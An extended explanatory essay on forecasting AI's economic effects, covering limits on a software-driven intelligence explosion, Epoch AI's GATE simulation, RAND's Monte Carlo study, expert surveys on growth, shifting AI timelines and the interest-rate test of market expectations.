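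These limits should matter least in mathematics and software, where thinking is nearly all of the work. But even AI research needs experiments, which use chips. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some researchers saw computing power as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

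A shortage of chips would matter less if extra thinking could replace experiments. According to Tadepalli, estimates range from no substitution to fairly easy substitution. If experiments account for half of the cost of AI research, the number of chips is fixed and σ is 0.5, then unlimited free researchers would only double the rate of progress. More efficient software would allow more experiments on the same chips, but it would help less with tests that have to run at full scale. Tadepalli's own model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, so its 49% figure is probably too high if these chips are scarce.

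### How many researchers can work at once

The ideas equation also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. With λ at 0.5, multiplying the number of researchers by a hundred makes progress ten times as fast, and multiplying it by a million makes progress a thousand times as fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

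AI research has similar delays. Each step in training a model depends on earlier steps, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any one experiment finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also need to avoid repeating each other's work, share what they learn and combine their results. They should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and read the same experiment logs. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in the number that can work together, but not an unlimited one.

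Trammell therefore adds a ceiling to the model. Useful research effort equals either the number of researchers or the number that current tools can coordinate, whichever is smaller. The ceiling rises as tools improve, and the result depends on how fast it does:

| Growth of the ceiling | Effect on an explosion that would otherwise occur |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | None |
| Slower than research effort, but faster than technology | Growth still explodes, but later |
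| Only fast enough for steady growth | Growth may be faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

Hardly anyone has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time, to see when adding agents stops helping. Past data can't show this, because labs have never had so many researchers that coordination was the main limit. An r above 1 is therefore weaker evidence for an explosion than it seems, but an r below 1 is still good evidence against an explosion from software alone.

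Ord reaches a related conclusion by looking at how long each cycle of the loop takes. Suppose AI doubles its speed in two years, doubles it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. Its speed would become infinite after four years. Now suppose no cycle can take less than three months, perhaps because training a new model takes that long. After four years AI would be at 32 times its starting speed, and from then on it would get 16 times faster every year. That would still be extraordinary progress, but the growth would be exponential, with no singularity.

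A true singularity requires the time for each cycle to shrink towards zero, which Ord thinks is very unlikely. He expects growth to accelerate while AI replaces slower human researchers, then settle at a fast steady rate, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit in its hardware, algorithms or training data. The length of the shortest possible cycle may therefore be more useful for forecasting growth than the date when a continuous model reaches infinity.

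### How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI now does a substantial part of the work at leading labs. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), engineers at the company each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

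Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. If AI did 26% of the tasks at no cost and staff moved to the rest, the weak-link formula with σ at 0.5 gives a speed-up of at most 1.8 times. The actual effect would be smaller, since staff have to supervise the AI and experiments still take time. The 45-fold increase in code is consistent with a speed-up this small, because code is only one input to research and more lines are not always more useful.

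It would help to know which tasks people still do. Tadepalli describes a catalogue by Favaro and Wright that sorts Anthropic's work on developing models into 378 kinds of task, weights them by staff time and rates how far AI has automated each one. But Anthropic published only the totals. If the remaining work is mostly choosing which experiments to run, it could be much harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over. Many of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views* expected AI to have more trouble coming up with good ideas than carrying them out.

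Results are a better test of whether AI is speeding up research than the amount of work AI does. METR's time horizons doubled every 196 days on average between 2019 and 2025 and every 131 days from 2023, and the latest doubling time is shorter still. AI speeding up research could explain this acceleration, but so could more chips and more staff. According to an estimate that Tadepalli uses, better algorithms account for only 46% of the growth in time horizons. We could separate these causes only if labs reported how much progress they make for a given amount of staff and computing power.

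### What the models leave out about superintelligence

Most of these models represent superintelligence only as more or faster researchers. Ord calls the result a labour explosion, because A measures how much AI work a chip can do, not how intelligent the AI is. Tadepalli illustrates the problem using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard ideas equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. That is hard to believe, and it is just as hard to believe that enough of today's researchers could match a superintelligence at everything.

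Tadepalli's model improves on this by allowing some tasks to be beyond a weaker AI, no matter how many copies of it run. But within each task, it still treats better work as equivalent to more work. Benjamin Jones's model can include an AI with unlimited ability, and it shows what such an AI could not speed up if experiments were still necessary. But the model takes the list of tasks as given, so it cannot predict whether a superintelligence would make those experiments unnecessary, for example with a simulation accurate enough to replace a drug trial.

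The omissions could make the forecasts too low or too high. AI that develops better judgement about which experiments to run would make faster progress than the same number of human-level researchers. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did together.

Economists can't easily fix this by adding intelligence itself to the equation, because intelligence has no natural unit. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. As Ord explains, a time horizon could even become infinite if AI never failed at the kinds of task in the test, though it might still be worse than people at other things.

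Even if a model gives an infinite value for A, weak links in the rest of the economy would still limit GDP. A software explosion would have a much larger effect on output if it also produced AI that could design capable robots and the factories to build them. The ideas equation can help estimate how soon such designs might arrive. Forecasting output after that requires estimates of construction times, investment rates and limits on materials, as it would for any other machine.

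## Running integrated simulations and testing their sensitivity

Most of the calculations so far take at least one part as given. Restrepo assumes a growth rate for computing power, and Korinek and colleagues set AI's future abilities in advance. But AI's abilities depend on how much people spend on chips and research, and that spending depends on how much AI has already raised output. An integrated simulation calculates abilities, spending and output together, year by year. It needs dozens of inputs, many of them guesses, so its results mean little until someone has tested how much they change when the inputs change.

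### How GATE turns spending into automation

Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) in March 2025. It simulates the world economy from 2025 onwards, and anyone can change its settings online. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop with three steps.

Spending buys effective compute, which is the amount of computation that chips perform multiplied by the efficiency of AI software. At the start of the simulation, a dollar's worth of chips performs about 10^18 operations a year. Hardware research improves only new chips, but software research also makes existing chips more useful. Both kinds of research follow the ideas equation, with a limit on how far each technology can improve. About 30% of computing power wears out each year.

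Expanding quickly is expensive because chip factories take years to build. If *x* is the computing power added in a year as a share of what already exists, GATE's default settings multiply the normal price by

((2x + 1)^4 − 1) / 8x.

Expanding the stock by 50% in one year therefore costs 3.75 times the normal price per unit. Doubling it costs 10 times as much per unit as normal, and tripling it costs 39 times as much.

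**Effective compute automates tasks.** Some of the compute trains AI models, and larger training runs produce models that can do more tasks. At the start, the largest run uses 5 × 10^25 operations. AI begins to take over more tasks when runs reach about 10^30.5 operations, and it can do all tasks at 10^36.5. Between those points, each tenfold increase in operations automates about a sixth of the tasks that people do at the start. Letting a model compute for longer while it works can make up for a training run that is about 300 times too small.

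The rest of the compute runs digital workers. A worker on the easiest task needs 10^15 operations a year, and one on the hardest needs 10^24. The compute available at the start could run ten trillion workers on the easiest task, but only 10,000 on the hardest, even if AI could already do it.

**Output pays for more compute.** GATE calculates output by combining the work of people and machines using the weak-link formula, with σ at about 0.6, and adding ordinary capital. An imaginary planner divides that output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research. The planner knows in advance how much compute each task will need, and chooses the split that gives households the most benefit over time. Higher output pays for more chips and research, which restarts the loop.

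### GATE's default results

With the default settings, the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, and world growth reaches 23% in 2027. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), who helped build the model, consider this growth rate extremely unlikely. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it exceeds 30% once roughly 50% to 70% are automated.

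Erdil, whom Cunningham quotes, does not personally predict that US growth will average 30% over ten years. In its documentation, Epoch AI describes the model's outputs as conditional forecasts and recommends using the model mainly to study general patterns.

The investment figure shows why the dates are unreliable. The GATE paper estimates that actual spending on AI computing was about $200 billion in 2024, so the planner's budget for the following year is 125 times as large. Potlogea and Ho take this partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, though they accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. The second explanation seems better, because the model assumes a planner who is certain that AI will eventually do every job, and no real investor has that certainty. Because investment drives the rest of the loop, a user who wants realistic dates should first replace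 the planner's budget with a plausible one.

The model has three optional settings meant to slow growth. The first reduces the return on research, since companies don't capture all the benefits of what they discover. In the second, investors believe there is a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks. The third stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three switched on, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it passes 30% around full automation.

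Potlogea and Ho conclude that explosive growth is more robust than they expected. That conclusion is too strong for the setting that varies investors' beliefs. Investors there fear that automation will stop at 30%, but in the simulation it never does. The setting therefore tests whether doubt delays investment, but not what happens if automation does stop at 30%.

### Changing one input, then several

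The simplest test is to change one input at a time and keep the others at their defaults. In GATE, the inputs linking compute to automation have the greatest effect on timing. The figure of 10^36.5 operations needed for full automation comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which compared AI training with the human brain and with evolution. Epoch AI considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 plausible. If training runs grow 100,000-fold per decade, which the documentation treats as the current trend, crossing that range would take 16 years. The point where automation starts to pick up also matters, because an earlier start spreads the same change over more years.

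Another important input is σ. GATE's default comes from averaging estimates for whole economies that run from 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of this sort as upper limits on σ between tasks, so 0.6 may be much too high. A simplified version of GATE's production step shows how much this matters. Suppose AI takes over a share *f* of tasks, digital workers are unlimited and all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. The economy's effective labour then rises to

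(1 / (1 − f))^(1/(1−σ))

times its old level.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 70% | 5.6 | 20 |

The first row helps explain how growth can exceed 20% when people still do most tasks. If effective labour rises 2.4-fold in five years and capital keeps up, output grows by about 20% a year. With σ at 0.3, it grows by about 11%. Much of GATE's early acceleration is therefore a rapid level effect, and it would be much weaker if automation were slower.

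The table also shows why changing one input at a time isn't enough. Starting from 1.7, raising the automated share to 50% adds about 1 and raising σ to 0.6 adds slightly less, but doing both adds 4. Testing each input separately and adding up the effects would miss more than half of the increase.

Some surprising results are errors. GATE has no exact solution, so a computer improves a first guess step by step and can stop too early. Epoch AI recommends changing the settings slightly whenever a result looks odd. If a tiny change in an input has a huge effect on growth, the calculation may be wrong. Users should also check the defaults. The GATE paper gives the default limit on software improvement as 10,000-fold in a table but 100,000-fold in the text, within a plausible range of 50-fold to 100-million-fold.

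### RAND's thousand simulations

A Monte Carlo study runs a model many times, varying all the uncertain inputs at once. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, uses this method to compare two scenarios up to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people with their work and research. In Agent World, AI agents can replace people in both, and buying more computing power creates more agents. Sytsma intends these scenarios as extremes, and assumes that the agents are safe and that the transition causes no disruption.

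The study worked as follows:

1. Sytsma chose a range for each uncertain input. Investment in computing hardware, for example, could be anywhere from 0.3% to 10% of GDP.
2. A method called Latin hypercube sampling drew 1,000 combinations. It divides each range into equally likely slices and takes one value from each, so that no part of a range goes untested.
3. For each combination, a computer simulated both worlds from the same starting point in 2025.
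4. Sytsma compared their average growth rates over the 20 years.

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, by only about 0.1 points on average. This happened when agents were inefficient and had little computing power.

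In different places, the report describes Agent World's economy in 2045 as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times as large as Tool World's. The model's result is 3.55 times. The similar figure of 3.68 is the ratio of Agent World's economy to one without AI.

Even 3.55 overstates the typical run, because it is a mean. The median growth gap of 2.6 points makes Agent World only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years, and the mean gap of 3.8 points makes it 2.1 times as large. The rest of the 3.55 comes from a few extreme runs, some of which end with Agent World several orders of magnitude larger. The 1.7 figure is therefore a better forecast of what will probably happen.

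### Finding what drives the spread

To find out which inputs mattered most, Sytsma trained a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, to predict the growth gap from the inputs. Sytsma then shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. The number of agents a unit of computing power can run mattered most, followed by the share of GDP invested in computing.

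Sytsma also grades the evidence for each input, which more studies should do. Capital's share of income is "well-established", but the number of agents that each unit of computing power can run is "highly speculative". At the high end of that range, an agent needs about as much computation as one estimate for the human brain, and at the low end it needs 1,000 times more. Investment in computing is "weakly grounded", with a range that runs from close to current spending on cloud services to something like a wartime mobilisation. The spread of results therefore mostly reflects guesses about these two inputs.

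The results also depend on how a study samples a range. If it samples the range for agents evenly, half the draws are above 0.005 agents per unit. If it samples the same range evenly in logarithms, so that each tenfold step is equally likely, half are above 0.0003, and the typical run has about a sixteenth as many agents for the same hardware.

A ranking of inputs also depends on how wide a range each input is given. One input in Sytsma's model determines whether AI agents make new ideas easier or harder to find. Changing it by 0.01 moves the growth gap by nearly a percentage point, and by up to three points near the ends of its range. But the range runs only from −0.03 to 0.03, and Sytsma calls it pure speculation. With a wider range, this input could have ranked near the top.

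Inputs that a study never varies don't appear in the ranking. Sytsma, for example, fixes the basic rate at which ideas get harder to find. In the study's equation, once the level of technology doubles, it takes about 1.5 times as much research to produce the same growth. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy implies almost nine times as much, although Sytsma cites their work as the source. None of the 1,000 runs uses a value close to the higher figure, which would greatly reduce what AI researchers add to growth.

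Users should also look for thresholds, because an average can hide a sudden jump. Agent World has only a small advantage in runs where AI agents make up less than a quarter of all researchers. When they make up over 90%, its growth rate in 2045 is higher by more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points, as different parts of the report give different figures. Sytsma attributes the jump to the rising difficulty of research, which only a huge number of agents can outpace.

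Sytsma suggests that economies that only partly adopt AI agents may miss most of the benefits. The simulations don't establish this, because the share of agents among researchers is a result of each run rather than an input. The runs with the highest shares also have cheap agents and heavy investment, which would raise growth anyway. A better test would raise the share in small steps while holding everything else constant.

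### Parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty

A Monte Carlo study measures uncertainty about the right numbers to put into a set of equations (parameter uncertainty), but not uncertainty about the equations themselves (model uncertainty). An interval that contains 95% of the runs has a 95% chance of containing the true outcome only if the equations are right and the parameter ranges reflect real probabilities.

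In Sytsma's model, agents can replace people in every job, so no combination of inputs produces an economy in which a few essential tasks still need people. The interval therefore can't include the effect of these weak links. GATE includes weak links but leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing, which makes its growth too slow. It also treats physical and cognitive tasks alike, without requiring robots for the physical ones, which makes its growth too fast. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge these omissions and say that testing a range of inputs cannot fully address them.

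Climate economists have argued about this problem for years. GATE is an integrated assessment model, a type of model economists developed to link output, emissions, warming and the damage from warming. Robert Pindyck argued in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that modellers had almost no evidence for the equation relating warming to lost output, and that the models gave a false impression of precision.

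Martin Weitzman (2012) showed how much a forecast of climate damage can depend on the choice of equation. In a standard equation based on Nordhaus's work, warming of 2.5°C reduces output by 1.5% and warming of 6°C reduces it by 8%. Weitzman proposed another equation that gives nearly the same loss at 2.5°C, 1.7%, but a loss of 50% at 6°C. We can't determine which equation is right using data from a world that has warmed by much less than 2.5°C. A Monte Carlo study that kept the standard equation and varied its coefficient would not show the possibility of such a large loss, since even doubling the coefficient raises the loss at 6°C only to 15%. AI forecasters also lack the data to choose between equations, because no economy has yet had machines that do most of the work.

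A partial remedy is to run several models with different equations and give each a probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that agents will be able to replace people everywhere, as in Sytsma's model, and expects a growth gap of only 0.5 points otherwise. The mean gap then falls from 3.8 to about 2.5 points. The 60% is a judgement, but stating it lets others dispute it.

Comparing models is useful only if they really differ. When Kenneth Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018) compared six climate-economy models, they found that uncertainty about the inputs they tested mattered more than differences between the models. That is reassuring only to the extent that the six models did not share mistakes. GATE and Sytsma's Agent World both assume that AI can eventually replace people at every task, so the accelerating growth in both models is not evidence for that assumption.

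## Using the forecasts of experts and financial markets

A forecaster who lacks the data to choose between models can also draw on the judgement of people who know the models, the history and the technology. Surveys record what these people expect, and bond prices reflect what investors expect when their own money is at stake.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public about the US economy up to 2050. The AI experts worked at AI companies or on AI policy. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and respondents spent an average of about eight hours on it.

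Each respondent gave an unconditional forecast, based on everything they believed, and further forecasts for three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Outperforms every freelance software engineer |
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Makes rapid advances in solar cells in automated labs | Cuts years of research to months or days |
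| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people; taxis drive themselves anywhere people can drive | Do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

An ability counts only if AI provides it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios don't specify how quickly firms and households would use it.

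The next table gives each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth, averaged over five years.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Unconditional, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Rapid progress, 2025–2029 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Rapid progress, 2045–2049 | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
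| 80% range for rapid progress, 2045–2049 | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists' range of 1% to 7% measures a typical economist's uncertainty and understates how much economists disagree. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' individual distributions, the top of the range rose to 8.4%.

The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth suggests that they expect some effect from AI, because it is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues use for comparison. Those eight forecasts range from 1.9% to 2.1% for the years to 2029. The economists also expect TFP to grow by 1.2% a year in 2025–2029 and 1.5% a year in 2045–2049, about 0.4 percentage points faster than the Congressional Budget Office expects in both periods. If AI explains that whole gap, the median economist expects an effect about six times as large as Acemoglu's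 0.07 percentage points, and in the middle of the OECD's 2024 range.

The forecasts for rapid progress are much harder to reconcile with the models. If progress is rapid, economists expect generative AI to assist with 24% of working hours by 2030. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, firms do 30% of all work with AI by then. The two measures differ, but they suggest broadly similar adoption. Yet the economists' growth rates imply that GDP would be only 6% to 7% larger after five years of rapid progress than after five years of slow progress. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% larger than it would be without AI. Most of the gap must come from different assumptions about how much each use of AI saves and how often it replaces a worker.

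According to the institute's summary of the survey, the economists' written reasons included slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Slow adoption is a good explanation for the forecast to 2029, but a less convincing one for the late 2040s, when robots that can do nearly all factory work as cheaply as humans would have existed for 15 years or more. Growth of 3.5% then implies either extremely slow adoption or bottlenecks that neither AI nor robots can remove.

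The survey may also misrepresent expert opinion. The organisers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey. Only two of the economists came from the group of well-known names, such as Nobel laureates. Adjusting the economists' answers for experience and region made little difference, but it can't correct for respondents being more willing than other economists to spend eight hours on questions about AI. Karger and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have stuck too closely to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. The organisers paid experts by the hour and gave prizes for the best explanations, so nobody earned more by being accurate.

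### What conditional questions reveal, and where they mislead

Conditional questions separate two beliefs that a single growth forecast combines: how likely a level of AI progress is, and what it would do to the economy. For 2045–2049, the median economist expects growth of 2.0% after slow progress, 2.8% after moderate progress and 3.5% after rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 2.6%, close to the unconditional forecast of 2.5%. (The match need not be exact, because this calculation mixes medians with averages.)

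The table shows how the beliefs interact when they are changed. The slow and moderate scenarios keep the same growth rates and the same odds relative to each other throughout.

| Chance of rapid progress | Rapid progress brings 3.5% growth | Rapid progress brings 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 6.2% |

Becoming far more confident that AI will progress rapidly hardly changes the growth forecast of someone who expects such progress to bring 3.5% growth, but it adds 2.7 percentage points to the forecast of someone who expects 10%.

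In February 2026 the institute asked some of the same questions of a separate group, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The median economist there gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey. The panel's economists still expected growth of 2.5% a year to 2029, or 3.0% if progress was rapid.

The difference between two conditional forecasts combines the effect of AI with the effects of anything else that differs between the two scenarios. A world with rapid AI progress probably also has more chip factories and fewer trade wars, which would raise growth anyway. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their estimate of lost jobs. Economists expect 55.0% of adults to be in the labour force by 2050 after rapid progress and 59.2% after slow progress. Applied to 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, the gap of 4.2 points gives about 11 million people, which Karger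 and colleagues round to 10 million jobs lost to AI.

Each scenario also combines abilities that may not arrive together. METR's results from November 2026 suggest that AI has already passed the slow scenario's standard for software, while few robots can yet unload a dishwasher reliably in an ordinary home. Respondents choosing the best overall match therefore have to weigh software against robots, and many wrote that they assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics than the descriptions implied. The 14% is therefore not a probability of general-purpose robots by 2030.

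The scenarios also don't specify what people would buy from such an economy. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) makes the same criticism of economic studies of AI in general, nearly all of which examine how AI could raise productivity but not what the extra productivity would be for. The omission matters most at high growth rates, because at 10% a year output doubles about every seven years, and someone has to buy it.

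### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham compares AI insiders with economists and institutions, and concludes that the two groups disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. On this view, if they agreed on what AI will be able to do, they would also largely agree about adoption and how easily AI can substitute for people. Karger and colleagues conclude the opposite from their survey. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* also attributes the disagreement to economics, because economists take weak links much more seriously as a limit on growth.

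Karger and colleagues measured the sources of disagreement with a variance decomposition. They fitted a probability distribution to each respondent's answers, combined the distributions, and split the total spread into parts. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–2029, the result was:

| Source of the spread | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 83.6% |
| Disagreement about growth within a given scenario | 16.1% |
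| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Disagreement therefore accounts for less than half of the spread, and nearly all of it is about what happens to the economy once AI has reached a given level. The pattern is the same in the forecasts for the late 2040s, where the corresponding figures are 19.4% and 0.3%.

The method can give the opposite result. Karger and colleagues constructed an example in which one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and another gives it 10%, while both expect it to greatly raise growth. In this example, disagreement about the odds accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement within scenarios for only 3%.

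But the 0.3% depends on how much the respondents think AI progress matters. Economists expect growth to be only about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it, so their disagreement about how likely rapid progress is hardly affects their growth forecasts. The variance from this disagreement increases with the square of that growth gap. If the same economists had expected rapid progress to add ten points, with all else equal, disagreement about AI progress would have contributed more variance than disagreement about its effects.

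The decomposition may also count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Two people can both expect the rapid scenario while one imagines AI that barely meets its description and the other imagines superintelligence. The resulting difference in their growth forecasts would count as economic. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small for their sample, because respondents described the scenarios in similar ways. It is probably larger for forecasts of the 2040s, because the scenarios stop in 2030 and any disagreement about AI progress over the following 15 years also counts as economic.

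Both diagnoses can be right because they come from comparing different people. Karger and colleagues mostly measure differences among economists, few of whom expect an explosion, and they concede that their sample may miss the most extreme views in the industry. Cunningham compares economists with insiders who do expect one. As the 2×2 table above shows, the date and odds of capable AI arriving determine the forecast for people who think it would transform growth, but hardly matter for people who think it would add a percentage point.

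Surveys of the public fit Cunningham's account better. In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that 91% of its responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so their disagreement was about future progress. In Karger and colleagues' survey, though, the public's growth forecasts were close to those of the AI experts. Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* argues that the divide between technologists and economists mostly disappears when both have to make forecasts, except where it matters most. The growth table is consistent with this, since AI experts and economists give identical forecasts for 2025–2029 but differ by 1.8 percentage points for the late 2040s under rapid progress.

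Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests a third explanation. The two sides stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, perhaps because of their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. Suppose one person begins with a 1% chance that growth will ever exceed 10% a year and another begins with 30%. Both then see evidence that is five times as likely if such growth is coming as if it isn't. The first should move to about 5% and the second to about 68%. Although they agree about the evidence, the gap between them grows from 29 percentage points to 63.

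Many economists started from historical growth rates in their written reasons, which supports this explanation. Someone who considers 10% growth almost impossible will forecast low growth in every scenario, so a survey would probably record such a difference as disagreement about economic effects. More evidence about AI's abilities would then do little to settle the dispute, while evidence of unusually fast growth in even one large industry would do more. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) is more hopeful about settling it, and traces the range of forecasts to three assumptions that each lead to predictions people can already test.

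### How forecast dates moved in 2026

Anyone who expects AI to greatly change growth also has to forecast when, and the published dates have moved a lot. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios, moved its forecasts much earlier. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author with the earliest forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. In December 2025, by contrast, a new version of the group's model had put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old version did.

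Others changed their minds in the same month. According to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026), the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he cites AI's rapid advance in mathematics as a major reason.

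A broader panel gave much later dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Panelists forecast when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Some of the 20-year gap arises because the forecasts answer different questions. AI could replace AI researchers years before it also outperforms good lawyers, teachers and managers. The panel also answered in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results. But wording and timing don't explain all of the disagreement, since Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, still gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate on Patel's podcast in late November.

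The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but it did not reach 50% for automating every occupation until 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer.

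Large revisions are not necessarily a sign of bad forecasting. A forecaster who learns something surprising should change their mind. But if they can predict the direction of their next revision, they should make it now. There is also a limit to how much a good forecaster's probabilities should move in total. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) show that if a probability starts at p, its squared changes should add up on average to

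p × (1 − p)

by the time the answer is known. Starting from 20%, the total is 0.16. A single jump from 20% to 60% uses up all of it, since 0.4² = 0.16. One such jump may be justified. A forecaster who makes several, especially in both directions, was probably too confident before each of them or overreacted to the news.

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates substantially in both directions within a year. That is a reason to treat its new dates as less certain than they appear, but not to return to the old ones, which forecasters made with less evidence. A wide range of dates is safer for a growth forecast than the latest median. If annual growth rises from 2% to 10% in 2030, the economy in 2050 will be 6.7 times as large as in 2030, compared with 2.2 times if the rise comes in 2045.

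### The interest-rate test

Investors who expected such growth should demand higher interest rates. In their 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH* (efficient-market hypothesis), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using interest rates to find out whether financial markets expect transformative AI. Halperin also co-wrote Karger and colleagues' survey.

The test relies on a standard relationship:

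real interest rate ≈ impatience + curvature × expected growth + yearly extinction risk

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation, and growth means growth in consumption per person. Impatience is the discount rate in Korinek and Suh's model of full automation, and curvature is the model's η. The higher the curvature, the faster an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save and would rather borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who think they may be dead in ten years also have little reason to save. Expecting either very good or very bad outcomes from AI should therefore raise real rates.

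With impatience of 1% a year and no extinction risk, the formula gives these rates:

| Expected growth | Curvature of 1 | Curvature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% | 21% |

With Korinek and Suh's values, the formula gives a real return of 40% (impatience of 4%, plus curvature of 2 times growth of 18%). An extinction risk of 1% a year would add one percentage point to the return.

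Chow, Halperin and Mazlish developed the argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They compared inflation-linked bonds and growth forecasts across countries, and found that long-term real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. Because real rates were low at the time, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

Real rates have not come close to 10% since then. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded around 2.5% for most of 2025, well above the negative yields of 2021 but below the roughly 4% on similar bonds around 2000. The 2025 yield is also slightly below what the formula gives for 2% growth. The level of interest rates is hard to explain even without AI, so changes in yields are more informative than a comparison with the formula.

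### How much a low yield rules out

A low yield is strong evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth. It is much weaker evidence that they consider it impossible. Suppose investors think growth may stay at 2% for ten years and then rise to 10% for the next twenty. With impatience of 1% and curvature of 1, the yield on a 30-year bond depends on the probability they give this:

| Chance of the acceleration | 30-year real yield |
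|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

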